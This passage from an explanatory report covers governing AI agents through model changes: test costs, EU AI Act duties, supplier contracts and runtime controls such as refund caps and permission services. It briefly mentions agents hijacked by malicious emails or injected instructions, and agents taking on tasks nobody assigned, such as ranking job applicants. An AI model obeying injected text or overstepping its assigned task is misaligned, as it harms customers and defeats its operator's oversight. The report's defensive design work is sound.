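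The gate might also be wrong, because two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large on 50 cases about one time in five. Chishti and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by intuition and don't know how many runs are enough to call a behaviour stable. Their experiment, which they present as exploratory, showed that grouped tests can reveal differences between models, but they did not use a gate to control a working agent or measure how many bad updates it stopped.

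A gate is most useful when the operator can keep the old model until a replacement passes, but retirement sets a deadline. If Opus 5.5 fails the practice's gate during the 60 days before Opus 4.7 shuts down, the practice can rewrite its instructions and test again, or try another model. If no model has passed by the last day, the practice has to accept one that failed or switch the agent off. It therefore needs to start testing more than one candidate when the notice arrives.

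### Suspension until someone has tested the agent again

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for financial institutions. An automated register lists every agent and its model, and suspends an agent as soon as it detects that the provider has changed the model's version. The institution then discards the old baseline, runs a new set of tests, and restores the agent only if it passes.

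The amount of testing depends on the agent's risk score:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the harm that a wrong output could cause, from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is a score for the agent's tools, capped at 20, with more points for tools whose effects are hard to reverse. An agent is in Tier 1 if its total score is 28.5 or more, Tier 2 if it is at least 15.2 but below 28.5, and Tier 3 if it is lower. The baseline requires 500 sample runs for Tier 1, 200 for Tier 2 and 50 for Tier 3, and people have to review at least a tenth of them. Tier 1 and Tier 2 agents can't get a waiver.

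Suppose the practice scores its agent 4 for harm, 4 for autonomy and 8 for tools. Its total would be 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 8 = 12.8, which is Tier 3 and requires 50 runs. A letting agency that scored 6 for harm, 5 for autonomy and 8 for tools would get 21.2, which is Tier 2 and requires 200. These requirements are modest for a bank, but at a firm without technical staff, an immediate suspension could leave tenants without answers until someone finds a day to run the tests.

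The agency can avoid a gap during a planned retirement by testing the replacement while the old model is still running and switching after the replacement passes. Immediate suspension matters more when a model changes without warning, but the register detects changes by checking the version through the provider's API, hourly for Tier 1 and weekly for Tier 3. This check would have missed the stricter classifier that came with Claude Fable 5's return, because the model's name did not change.

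The baseline also causes a problem for hosted models because it requires the agent's written reasoning, which the provider may withhold. Narayanan and Nagaraj convert each sample of this reasoning into a list of numbers and average the lists. They later compare the average from live use with this baseline average, and a large difference leads to a review or a suspension. OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning, and a request for Fable 5's can trigger a refusal, so an operator might have to work from a summary, if the provider offers one. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

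The researchers tested parts of the design in a simulation with 17 imaginary agents and no language model. When they made one agent fail, the system blocked exactly the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. The monitor also distinguished all seven agents with artificially altered data from the ten without. Because the researchers generated both the normal data and the alterations, this result shows that the calculations work as intended but is little evidence of how many false alarms real agents would cause. They did not simulate the rule that suspends an agent after a version change, which remains a proposal.

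### Counting the requests whose outcome changes

The drift statistic in *RADE*, which is the share of saved requests whose outcome differs between versions, takes less work than a full set of tests. It can also reveal a change that does not show in the totals. For example, the old model might pass requests 1 to 10 out of 100 to the receptionist, while the new one passes requests 11 to 20. Both refer 10 per cent of requests to her, but the drift is 20 per cent, and ten people who used to reach her now get an automatic answer.

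As in the Gemini tests, some of the drift is random. If a model refers a request to the receptionist with probability q, two runs of the same model will disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). When q is 90 per cent, they disagree 18 per cent of the time. An operator who measured 23 per cent drift on such requests after an upgrade should attribute only about 5 points of it to the new model. The operator has to measure how often two runs of the old model disagree before that model shuts down.

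*RADE* is a conceptual paper. It does not test the statistic on a deployed system or set a level of drift that should stop an upgrade.

### What the tests cost

The cost depends mostly on how rare a failure the operator wants to rule out. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test, known as the 95 per cent upper bound. For large n it is very close to

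p = 3 / n

The table assumes that each run costs $0.20, which is plausible for a task with several steps, and that a person takes two minutes to judge each result. The 50, 200 and 500 runs match the sample sizes in *Recursive Governance*, although Narayanan and Nagaraj chose those numbers for a different purpose.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Model cost | Judging time |
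|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | $10 | 1.7 hours |
| 200 | 1.5% | $40 | 6.7 hours |
| 500 | 0.6% | $100 | 17 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $600 | 100 hours |

To claim a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, an operator needs about 3,000 test runs without a failure. Those runs cost $600, as much as a year of running an agent at $50 a month, and the operator must pay for them again each time the model changes. A model snapshot adopted at launch may be retired after only 12 to 16 months, so retesting after retirements alone could nearly double the cost of running the agent.

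An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05 per cent, half the claimed limit, would still have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If it failed once, the operator would need about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim.

The runs also have to be independent and resemble the agent's real work. Running 30 messages 100 times each gives 3,000 results, but they mainly show how the agent handles those 30 messages.

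Comparing two models can be much cheaper if the difference is large. The usual formula for the number of runs per version is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The constants give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. About 42 runs per version are enough to detect a fall from 94 to 71 per cent, the change in Zang's example. Both versions together would cost about $17.

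Detecting a fall from 99.9 to 99.5 per cent takes about 2,900 runs per version, or roughly $1,170 for both versions. Failures become five times as common, roughly as they did for Promptfoo's customer, but detecting the change takes 70 times as many runs because failures are so rare. A small operator can therefore afford to detect a large drop in a new model's resistance to injected instructions, but it will struggle to show that a rare and serious mistake has stayed rare.

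Whether testing is worth the expense depends on what a failure costs. *RADE* adds up the price of the model, retries, human review and expected failures. It leaves out harms that can't sensibly be priced, such as a serious clinical error, and sets a fixed limit on them instead. The letting agency described earlier would make about 6.5 more false promises a month if its new model broke the repair-date rule in 2 per cent of cases instead of 0.5 per cent. At an assumed $40 each, those promises would cost $259 a month. Detecting that difference takes about 860 runs per version, or $344 for both. The agency would recover that in six weeks if the result led it to a better model, but a person would need 57 hours to judge all 1,720 results.

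Judging test results often costs more than the model does, so operators can save most by automating it. Software can easily check whether the agent called the cancellation tool without first offering another appointment, but not whether a message was kind. Some test tools use another language model to judge such cases, as Zang's sample test does in part, but the provider may retire that model too. If the judge and the agent change together, the operator can't tell which one caused a different score.

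Running the new model alongside the old one during the notice period would also help. The inbox agent could send every check to both models, while the harness carried out only the old model's tool calls. In thirty days that would produce 2,880 comparisons from real messages, with no test messages written for them. The trial would cost $248 on Claude Opus 5.5. If 5 per cent of the outcomes differed, the operator would need to read 144 pairs, which would take about five hours at two minutes each.

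This trial would miss mistakes that both models make, as well as differences in wording that leave the outcome the same. It also works best for the first step of a task. If the new model chooses a different tool call and the harness doesn't run it, the operator can't see what the model would have done next without simulating the tool.

### Sharing the cost

Many small operators have similar agents, so they may be able to share their tests. If 100 physiotherapy practices used the same model and harness, each could spend $6 to run 30 cases, and together they would have results from 3,000 cases. A professional association could write the cases once, run them when a provider announced a new model, and publish the results before the provider shut down the old one.

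Shared results are less reliable the more the agents differ. If all 3,000 runs were clean, the practices could say that their average failure rate was probably below 0.1 per cent. But that average is also consistent with 99 agents that never fail and one that fails 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because its owner wrote an ambiguous rule. That practice's own 30 runs could not rule out such a rate. Shared tests are therefore most reliable for what the agents have in common, such as a standard booking tool or an attack that works the same way against all of them.

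Whoever runs the test suite should preferably not sell any of the models it tests. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its evaluation service, Evals, and directed users to Promptfoo, which it had already agreed to buy in a deal announced in March (eWeek, *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo to Strengthen AI Agent Security*, 2026). OpenAI says it will continue to develop Promptfoo's open-source tool, so anyone can inspect the code and run it on other companies' models. Operators would still have reason to want someone else to choose the test cases and publish the comparisons. The closure also shows that an operator should keep a copy of its tests outside the service that runs them.

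A public test suite can become less useful as people use it. Zang warns that models may have seen benchmark questions during training, which raises their scores without making them safer. Attackers can also read the cases. Private cases and regular changes, suggested earlier for providers' tests, would help here too, but the association would have to pay someone to write the new cases.

Each practice would still need its own cases for its own rules. Fifty cases would cost about $10 and take under two hours to judge. If all fifty passed, the practice could say that its agent probably breaks those rules less than 6 per cent of the time. That is a much weaker claim than 0.1 per cent, but a firm with a $50 agent could afford to renew it whenever the model changed.

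## Who answers for the model: EU law and supplier contracts

If a provider changes its model and the physiotherapy practice's agent starts cancelling appointments, patients will complain to the practice. The law and the practice's contracts determine whether it can demand information, repairs or money from anyone else. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, divides duties among the companies that make models, those that build systems on them and those that use the systems.

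The Act uses "provider" for two kinds of company. A model provider is a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A system provider develops a working AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. If the practice is in Ireland and assembled its agent from OpenClaw, Claude and its own instructions, it is probably both the system provider and the deployer. If it bought a finished agent, the seller would be the system provider and the practice only the deployer.

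### What a model provider must disclose

Article 53 of the Act has applied to model providers since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires two sets of documents. The first describes how the company trained and tested the model and includes the evaluation results, and the company must give it to regulators on request. The second must give system providers that intend to build on the model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the second set, starting with a general description of the model.

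The practice built its own agent, so it is probably entitled to the documentation that Article 53 requires for businesses that build on a model. But Article 53 mentions evaluation results only in the documentation for regulators, so a regulator can demand the results behind a system card and the practice cannot. The model's supplier may also withhold trade secrets.

Model providers must keep both sets of documents up to date, but they only have to make them available, and Article 53 sets no deadline for telling customers about changes. The article also concerns the model, so it might not cover a new classifier or routing rule. The practice could argue that it needs to know about the classifier to understand the model's limitations, but the wording does not settle the point.

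If a model provider refuses to supply the documents, the practice can complain to the Commission. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints in any official EU language, but not anonymous ones. The practice would have to explain why it counts as a system provider and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The channel covers breaches of the rules for models, such as missing documentation, so it would not help a practice whose only complaint was that the agent had started booking appointments on the wrong day.

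A company that switches to an open-weight model can lose this entitlement. Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and architecture, do not have to prepare either set of documents unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

An operator that trains a model further can become a model provider itself. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines use computing power as an indicator. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) gives the threshold as one third of the computation that went into the original model. A common estimate of training computation is

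operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would have taken about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, so the threshold would be 2.4 × 10²³. Training it further on 5 million tokens of the practice's own messages would take 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, a millionth of the threshold. Editing an instruction file involves no training. Small operators are therefore very unlikely to become model providers, but they can easily become providers of a high-risk system.

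### Which duties apply, and when

The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed most of these rules.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
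| Support staff in learning about AI | System providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, reworded in July 2026 |
| Document the model | Model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | System providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text, if the system was on the market before 2 August 2026 | System providers | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III | Mainly system providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
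| Rules for high-risk products in Annex I | Mainly system providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

Booking physiotherapy appointments does not appear to be a high-risk use. For now, the practice mainly has to help its staff understand the agent and make sure patients know they are writing to an AI agent. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL has urged its members to check the transparency rules without delay, because the postponement did not affect those rules. The practice may also have to mark the agent's text as machine-generated, and would probably need the model provider's help because it cannot change how Claude produces text.

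### One new line in the instructions

Suppose the practice advertises for a physiotherapist in 2028, and 40 CVs arrive in the inbox that the agent already reads. The owner adds an instruction telling the agent to rank the applicants and draft rejections for the lower half.

Screening job applicants is a high-risk use. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. Schnurr gives a similar example of a company using a general-purpose system to filter CVs. The practice can therefore take on these duties by using its agent to screen applicants, even if its model, harness and monthly bill stay the same.

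The company now has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, arrange human oversight and show that the agent is accurate and robust. Before using the agent for hiring, it also has to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. It can do this assessment itself, because biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that currently involve outside assessors. Under the July amendment, small companies are also due to get a simplified documentation form.

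As a deployer, the practice also has duties under Article 26, which the amendment left unchanged. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If the system appears to pose a risk, they must stop using it and report the problem. They must also tell applicants that they are using it. A person could read all 40 CVs in two hours, at three minutes each.

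The classification is less clear if the receptionist ranks the applicants herself and asks the agent only to summarise their CVs. Schnurr notes that a system provider can classify a listed use as not high-risk if the system performs only a preparatory task. The provider must document this judgement, and a regulator may disagree with it.

An agent can also take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned. If the owner had only written "deal with the inbox", one model might forward the CVs and its replacement might rank them. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to this situation, because the article rests on the assumption that someone deliberately changed the system's purpose. The practice could avoid the problem by collecting applications in a mailbox that the agent cannot open.

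### If the provider changes a classifier

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not foreseen or planned for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

This rule does not cover the ordinary booking agent, because the agent is not high-risk. If Anthropic added a stricter classifier or sent more requests to another model, the Act's modification rules would not require the practice or Anthropic to retest the agent.

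The hiring agent is different because Schnurr lists changed filters and replaced safeguards, along with changes to the model itself, among the changes that can affect a high-risk system's compliance. Suppose the agent runs on Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. A stricter biology classifier flags the CVs of three applicants who have worked in virology laboratories, so Opus 4.8 scores those three and Fable 5 scores the other 37. If Opus gives lower scores for the same experience, a safety filter unrelated to the job puts those three applicants at a disadvantage.

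Whether that is a substantial modification depends partly on what the practice wrote in its original assessment. If it named both models, tested them on the same CVs and set a limit on how far their scores may differ, a handover to Opus 4.8 would be a foreseen change. Schnurr points out that system providers can choose how broadly to define this first assessment. But if the practice wrote only "the model may change", it would have foreseen the change without assessing its effects. If the practice does need a new assessment, EU guidance on product rules suggests that it need not repeat tests of anything the change did not affect.

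The practice also has to know that the change happened. Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies in the supply chain should notify one another of modifications. The practice could therefore need a new assessment because of an update it was not told about. Abraham and Bucknall's proposed component trigger would help to close this gap.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for the new assessment. Article 25 gives a system provider's duties to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system. Read literally, this could make Anthropic the provider of thousands of hiring systems it has never seen, because it changed a filter. A regulator seems unlikely to accept that reading, but the alternative is to hold the practice responsible for a change it neither made nor knew about. Schnurr leaves open how changes to a model relate to the high-risk systems that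 depend on it.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when several systems are connected. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set how sensitive its alarms are afterwards. An update that was planned for in the first system's assessment makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was calibrated on the old scores, so it may become worse at detecting patients in danger. Yet neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification on its own.

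Schnurr recommends normally keeping routine updates outside the rule, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. Regulators could also check periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial change. The think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which stand to gain from a lenient rule. According to the paper, these companies are not responsible for its contents.

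If the practice put its hiring agent into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules would apply only once the agent's design changed significantly. Neither the amended article nor its explanatory recital specifies whether a new model counts as such a change. Anthropic would probably retire the agent's model by 2030, since the snapshots described earlier lasted between 12 and 29 months, and replacing the model might bring the agent under the high-risk rules.

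### Information for high-risk systems

The July amendment strengthened the practice's right to information if it builds a high-risk system. When a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. OpenAI's usage policies probably do not amount to such a statement, because they require human review of high-stakes decisions in several areas but do not ban AI from them.

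A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendment added AI models to the list of components and made breaches of both rules punishable by fines. Schnurr notes that the rule on written agreements has no opt-out, which leaves it unclear whether a company that has ruled out high-risk uses must still help.

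Anthropic will probably publish standard wording, since it will not negotiate a separate agreement with every $15 customer. The Commission's AI Office may also recommend voluntary model contract terms that anyone can use for free. Such terms would help the practice most if they required notice of changes to classifiers and routing, because the article mentions only "necessary information".

### Can an agent supplier blame the model?

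Many small operators will buy a finished agent from a supplier that writes the harness and instructions but pays Anthropic or OpenAI for the model. When a customer asks for guarantees, the supplier may reply that it cannot give them because it does not own the model.

An October 2026 article on the legal news site Mondaq argues that this reply describes the supplier's contract with the model provider but does not settle what the supplier owes its customer. In outsourcing contracts, a company normally remains responsible for its subcontractors because it chose them, manages the relationship and charges for the combined service, while the customer has no contract with them.

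Suppliers once made a similar argument about cloud computing. Some wanted to exclude cloud failures from their uptime promises, treat them as events beyond their control, or pay customers only what they themselves recovered from the cloud company. Customers resisted, and suppliers began managing the risk with backup systems, recovery plans, insurance and higher prices. In the meantime, customers often moved work to the cloud only if the existing controls were adequate for it.

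Suppliers have a stronger case with AI models. They buy access on standard terms they cannot realistically negotiate, and often learn about changes at the same time as everyone else. They cannot see the training data, test every possible output or explain why the model made a particular decision. If they guarantee the model's behaviour, they may owe customers money they cannot recover from the model provider.

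Mondaq accepts that relying on a cloud provider differs from relying on a model. A cloud failure mainly affects whether a service is available and secure, whereas the model performs much of the work the customer is buying. An agent that handles complaints could stay online after an update but begin issuing refunds in different cases. Backups also help less, because a second model, unlike a second data centre, may apply the rules differently.

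The letting agency's repair dates show why a supplier might refuse a full guarantee. Suppose the agency pays a supplier $100 a month, and the supplier promises that no more than 1 per cent of the 432 repair messages a month will contain a false date and agrees to pay $40 for each one above that limit. If a model update raises the rate to 2 per cent, the supplier owes about $173 a month, more than the agency pays. If the supplier has 200 similar customers on the same model, it owes $34,560 a month against $20,000 in revenue. Insurance works best when customers suffer losses at different times, but one update would affect all of these customers at once.

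A supplier is still better placed than its customers to test the model. At the earlier rates of $0.20 and two minutes of judging per run, 300 runs would cost $60 and take ten hours to judge. If none failed, they would be enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Shared among 200 customers with similar agents, that is $0.30 and three minutes each.

### Promises a supplier can keep

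Mondaq therefore recommends narrower commitments, backed by testing, oversight and remedies. The examples in the table apply this approach to small operators.

| Subject | What the supplier controls | A promise it could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent's tools and limits | No refund above $50 without a person's approval |
| Records | The harness's logs | Keep every tool call, and the model named in each response, for a year |
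| Data handling | What it sends to the model | Remove dates of birth before sending a message |
| Notice | How quickly it passes on news | Tell customers within two working days of a provider's announcement |
| Model changes | When it switches models, unless the provider forces the change | Run the agreed tests first, and suspend any function that fails |
| Behaviour | Instructions and tests, but not the model | Report the results of agreed tests, and refund fees if they fall below a set score |

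A supplier can only partly keep some of these promises. It can remove personal details from a message, but it cannot control everything the model provider does with the rest. It also cannot give notice of a silent update it has not discovered, but it could promise to run a weekly check like the $13-a-year text test described earlier.

Mondaq suggests that if a new model does not meet the agreed standard, the contract could let the customer reduce the agent's authority, suspend the affected function, or leave with a refund and help moving the work elsewhere. The right to suspend is probably the most useful to a small operator, because the operator can use it immediately and without a lawyer.

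Records matter because a supplier will usually not accept responsibility for harm caused by the customer's own instructions. If the letting agency's agent promises a false repair date, the agency may blame the new model and the supplier may blame an ambiguous rule. Replaying old messages could help settle the argument, but only if somebody saved them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* warns that two organisations hold the records when a company uses a hosted model. It recommends that, before relying on such a model for important work, a company make sure it can reconstruct an incident from the records it can access. Anthropic stores Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which would not help an agency that discovered a problem after two months.

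### The model provider's own terms

Operators that buy directly from a model provider have no supplier to share the risk. According to *The Agentic Enterprise*, all leading model providers hold the customer responsible, as standard, for what the model outputs once it is in use, and most agreements do not require the provider to warn customers if it discovers systematically biased or harmful outputs. These are broad claims, and contracts differ and change, so an operator should check its own terms.

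Providers publicly promise less than an operator needs. A provider that gives notice before retiring a model, or offers a fixed snapshot of it, has not thereby committed to keeping its classifiers unchanged. Even Cursor's custom contract let OpenAI cancel.

A right to compensation may also be worth little, because software contracts often limit a supplier's liability to the fees paid over the previous year. Under such a limit, a customer that pays $15 a month could recover at most $180, however much harm the agent caused. The provider would have to charge much more to accept more risk, since it doesn't know whether a $15 customer uses the model to sort recipes or to schedule medical appointments.

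### How banks deal with vendors' models

Banks have more bargaining power, and their supervisors examine how they manage suppliers. RiskTemplate (2026) describes a US framework for managing AI risk in financial services that addresses "fourth parties", the suppliers of a bank's suppliers. If a bank buys a customer-service agent from a software company that uses Claude, Anthropic is the fourth party.

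The framework, which covers generative AI but is not binding, calls for suppliers to disclose which AI companies they use and for banks to have the right to leave if those companies create unacceptable risks. It also holds the bank accountable for risks beyond its direct supplier. According to RiskTemplate, a commercial website, the main US bank regulators are moving towards the same expectations, but this is a prediction about how examiners will behave, not a legal requirement.

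The comparison is still useful to small operators. The letting agency can ask its supplier the same questions about which model the agent uses, who hosts it, and whether the agency can leave if either changes. A supplier that wants banks as customers may already have the answers. But the agency has much less power than a bank to insist on them, and no supervisor will object if it goes ahead without them.

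Ordinary supplier reviews may not be enough even for a bank. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, these reviews assume that the buyer controls when new versions arrive and can reproduce a failure on its own systems. A bank that uses a hosted model may be unable to do either, although it can afford more tests and more people to watch the results.

### An individual with a cheap agent

Many people run OpenClaw for themselves. Suppose a woman uses it to sell furniture from her late mother's house. The agent answers buyers, agrees prices and arranges collection, but it promises the same table to two people.

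The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, excludes anyone who uses an AI system for a "personal non-professional activity". Someone who runs an agent only for such an activity therefore has no deployer's duties. To use the complaints channel, they would have to show the Commission that they count as a system provider, and they might struggle to do so. They can read whatever their model provider publishes, but they probably can't demand more.

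The buyers will still expect the seller to answer for the promise. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) analyses such situations using the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A person who appoints a human agent has to decide how much authority to give, how to supervise the agent and whether the agent may delegate work. Kolt argues that AI agents raise the same problems but that the usual solutions may not work, because incentives, monitoring and enforcement are less effective when an agent acts very quickly and nobody can interpret its decisions. The seller gave the agent its authority, but the provider's model determined whether "I'll take it" was treated as a firm offer.

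If she enjoys the work and starts buying furniture to resell, her use of the agent will no longer be purely personal, even if the model, the instructions and the monthly bill stay the same. She will then have to help anyone who runs the agent with her to learn about AI, and she will probably have to make sure buyers know that they are writing to a machine.

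## Controls that do not depend on the model

An operator who is responsible for an agent but cannot control its model can still limit what the agent can do. The blocking rules and spending caps described earlier are simple ways to do this. Several designs from 2026 go further, letting the agent plan freely but having separate software decide whether each important action goes ahead.

### Evidence from separate sources

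A prescription for a controlled drug requires a doctor's judgement, as well as a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a different source. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*.

Suppose an online shop's agent tries to refund a customer $40 because a parcel arrived late. The agent has no direct access to the payment system, so the refund takes four steps.

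1. The agent declares the refund to a program called the hub. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects the evidence from independent services. The order database confirms that the customer paid, and the courier confirms the delivery date. Each service signs its answer with its own cryptographic key, and the signature also covers the identifier and an expiry time.
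3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule to the facts. It refuses the refund if anything is missing.
4. If the rule allows the refund, the hub either makes it or gives the agent a permit for that refund only. It records the decision in a log that reveals later alterations.

The agent cannot forge the courier's answer because it does not have the courier's key. It also cannot reuse an answer from last week, because that answer would carry a different identifier. The hub would apply the same rule if the shop replaced Claude with GPT-6.

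Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept and describes two applications, prescribing drugs and releasing software. In the software example, the hub requires passing tests, two approvals and no serious known vulnerabilities. The paper argues for the design but does not measure its speed, its cost or the number of mistakes it prevents.

It also acknowledges that the hub can confirm the courier signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. Someone still has to decide which actions need evidence and write a sensible rule for each. A more basic problem for a small shop is that its courier probably doesn't offer signed statements of this kind.

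### Permission before every action

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a system that their company, Aurite AI, is testing with customers. Before acting, an agent sends a request to a central service. The service verifies which program sent the request, compares the action and its details with the operator's policy, and permits or refuses the action.

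The service refuses any type of action that nobody has defined. If the shop's agent tried to issue store credit for the first time, the service would block the attempt and show it to the operator, who could then write a rule for store credit. The service keeps one entry per type of action rather than per attempt, because a blocked agent's retries could otherwise fill the database.

The service also checks a kill switch at every request, so an operator can stop an agent at its next action. It signs a record of each decision and links it to the previous one. Customers can export these records and verify them with a separate tool, which would help in a dispute with the company that runs the service.

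Oswal and Cadeddu consider checks inside the agent's own software structurally weak, because one fault or careless update can affect both the agent and its controls. This criticism applies to blocking rules in a harness such as OpenClaw. However, they accept that such checks are enough when an agent has a few fixed actions, works within one organisation and never has to prove its conduct to outsiders. Many small operators run agents of this kind.

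The central service delays every action and needs extra software beside each agent. It also takes several times as much code to set up as an ungoverned agent, although later agents can reuse most of that code. If the service fails, every agent that relies on it has to stop.

Oswal and Cadeddu state that their paper is "not an evaluation", and they report no measured outcomes. Their system runs in a few private pilots. Its check on the agent's components is meant to detect changes such as a model endpoint that now sends requests elsewhere, but it is not yet connected to the service that grants permission. Without that check, the service would still enforce a refund limit after Claude Fable 5 handed a request to Opus 4.8, but it would not detect that the model had changed.

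They also admit that one of their verification programs checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A control that doesn't depend on the model can still fail, so an operator should occasionally attempt a forbidden action to confirm that the software blocks it.

### Authority that shrinks when evidence lapses

The same limits may not suit every model. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a design in which software reduces an agent's authority when the evidence supporting that authority no longer applies.

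Shajari distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. The bookkeeper's 98 per cent result for reading receipts was still a genuine test result after OpenAI repaired GPT-6 Sol's image encoding, but it no longer described the system she was using. In Shajari's notation, a piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence that meets both conditions supports claims about the agent. The operator's policy then translates those claims into limits, which can never exceed a ceiling that the operator has set.

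A counter called the authority epoch goes up whenever the limits change. Every approval carries the number that was current when the software granted it. If an agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41 and the limits shrink before the order leaves the queue, the gateway rejects the order because the current epoch is 42, and the agent has to request approval again.

Shajari tested a prototype with a trading agent and a simulated broker. When the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated, the largest permitted order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and the agent lost the authority to trade live. The agent regained its authority when the market returned to those conditions. Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, but changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. The gateway rejected an outdated approval before it reached the broker.

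In another test, a more risk-tolerant policy allowed live trading to continue after the same loss of evidence, with orders of up to $5,000. The operator therefore still has to decide how much authority a given amount of evidence justifies.

These tests show that the software follows its rules in the scenarios Shajari wrote, but not that it would reduce losses in a real business. The paper also acknowledges that the old authority stays in force if nobody observes a change. This weakness matters for hosted models because, after a silent update, the agent would keep its $10,000 limit unless a detector outside the provider raised an alarm.

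### A refund agent that can lose at most $3,500

A small shop can set a useful limit with much simpler software. Suppose its agent can refund up to $50 at a time and $500 a day, and the owner reviews the refunds once a week. The most the agent can lose before a review is

daily cap × days between reviews = $500 × 7 = $3,500

This limit would hold even if the provider retrained the model, a request went to a fallback model, or a fraudster took control of the agent with a malicious email. The owner does not have to test the model to establish it.

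The limit holds only if the software enforces both caps correctly and the agent can do nothing except issue refunds. The software can apply the $50 cap by checking the amount of the current refund, but the $500 cap is harder to enforce because it requires a running total. Marín and Chaudhary note that policy engines such as the one in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore evaluate each action without tracking earlier ones. On its own, such an engine would approve an eleventh $50 refund in a day, even though it would exceed the $500 cap.

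The running total can also go wrong when the agent handles two customers at once. If the agent has already refunded $460 that day, the software could check two $40 requests against that same total and approve both, bringing the total to $540. The software should therefore reserve the money for each refund before approving it.

The time of the review matters too. If the daily total resets at midnight but the owner checks at noon on Mondays, the week between reviews includes parts of eight calendar days, so the agent could refund $4,000. To keep the limit at $3,500, the owner could review at the reset or have the software total the refunds from the previous 24 hours.

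Even caps that work perfectly do not ensure that refunds are justified. Suppose the agent makes 40 refunds a week, averaging $30 each. If the old model is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the shop loses about $24 a week. If a new model is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, the shop loses about $240. The software blocks neither loss because both are far below the cap. After the change of model, the shop's maximum loss is still the same, but it needs new tests to establish whether 98 per cent of refunds are still justified.

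### Harms that the caps miss

The $3,500 limit applies only to refunds paid. An agent that refused every refund would stay within the limit but might break consumer law and ruin the shop's reputation. An agent could also refuse some groups of customers more often than others. Marín and Chaudhary propose statistically comparing each group with everyone else, because individual decisions can look reasonable while the overall pattern is unfair. A shop with 40 refunds a week would need a long time to detect anything but a large difference.

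An agent that writes to customers can also cause harm through its messages. It could promise someone a $400 refund or send one customer's address to another. The payment software would block the refund, but the customer would still have the promise in writing.

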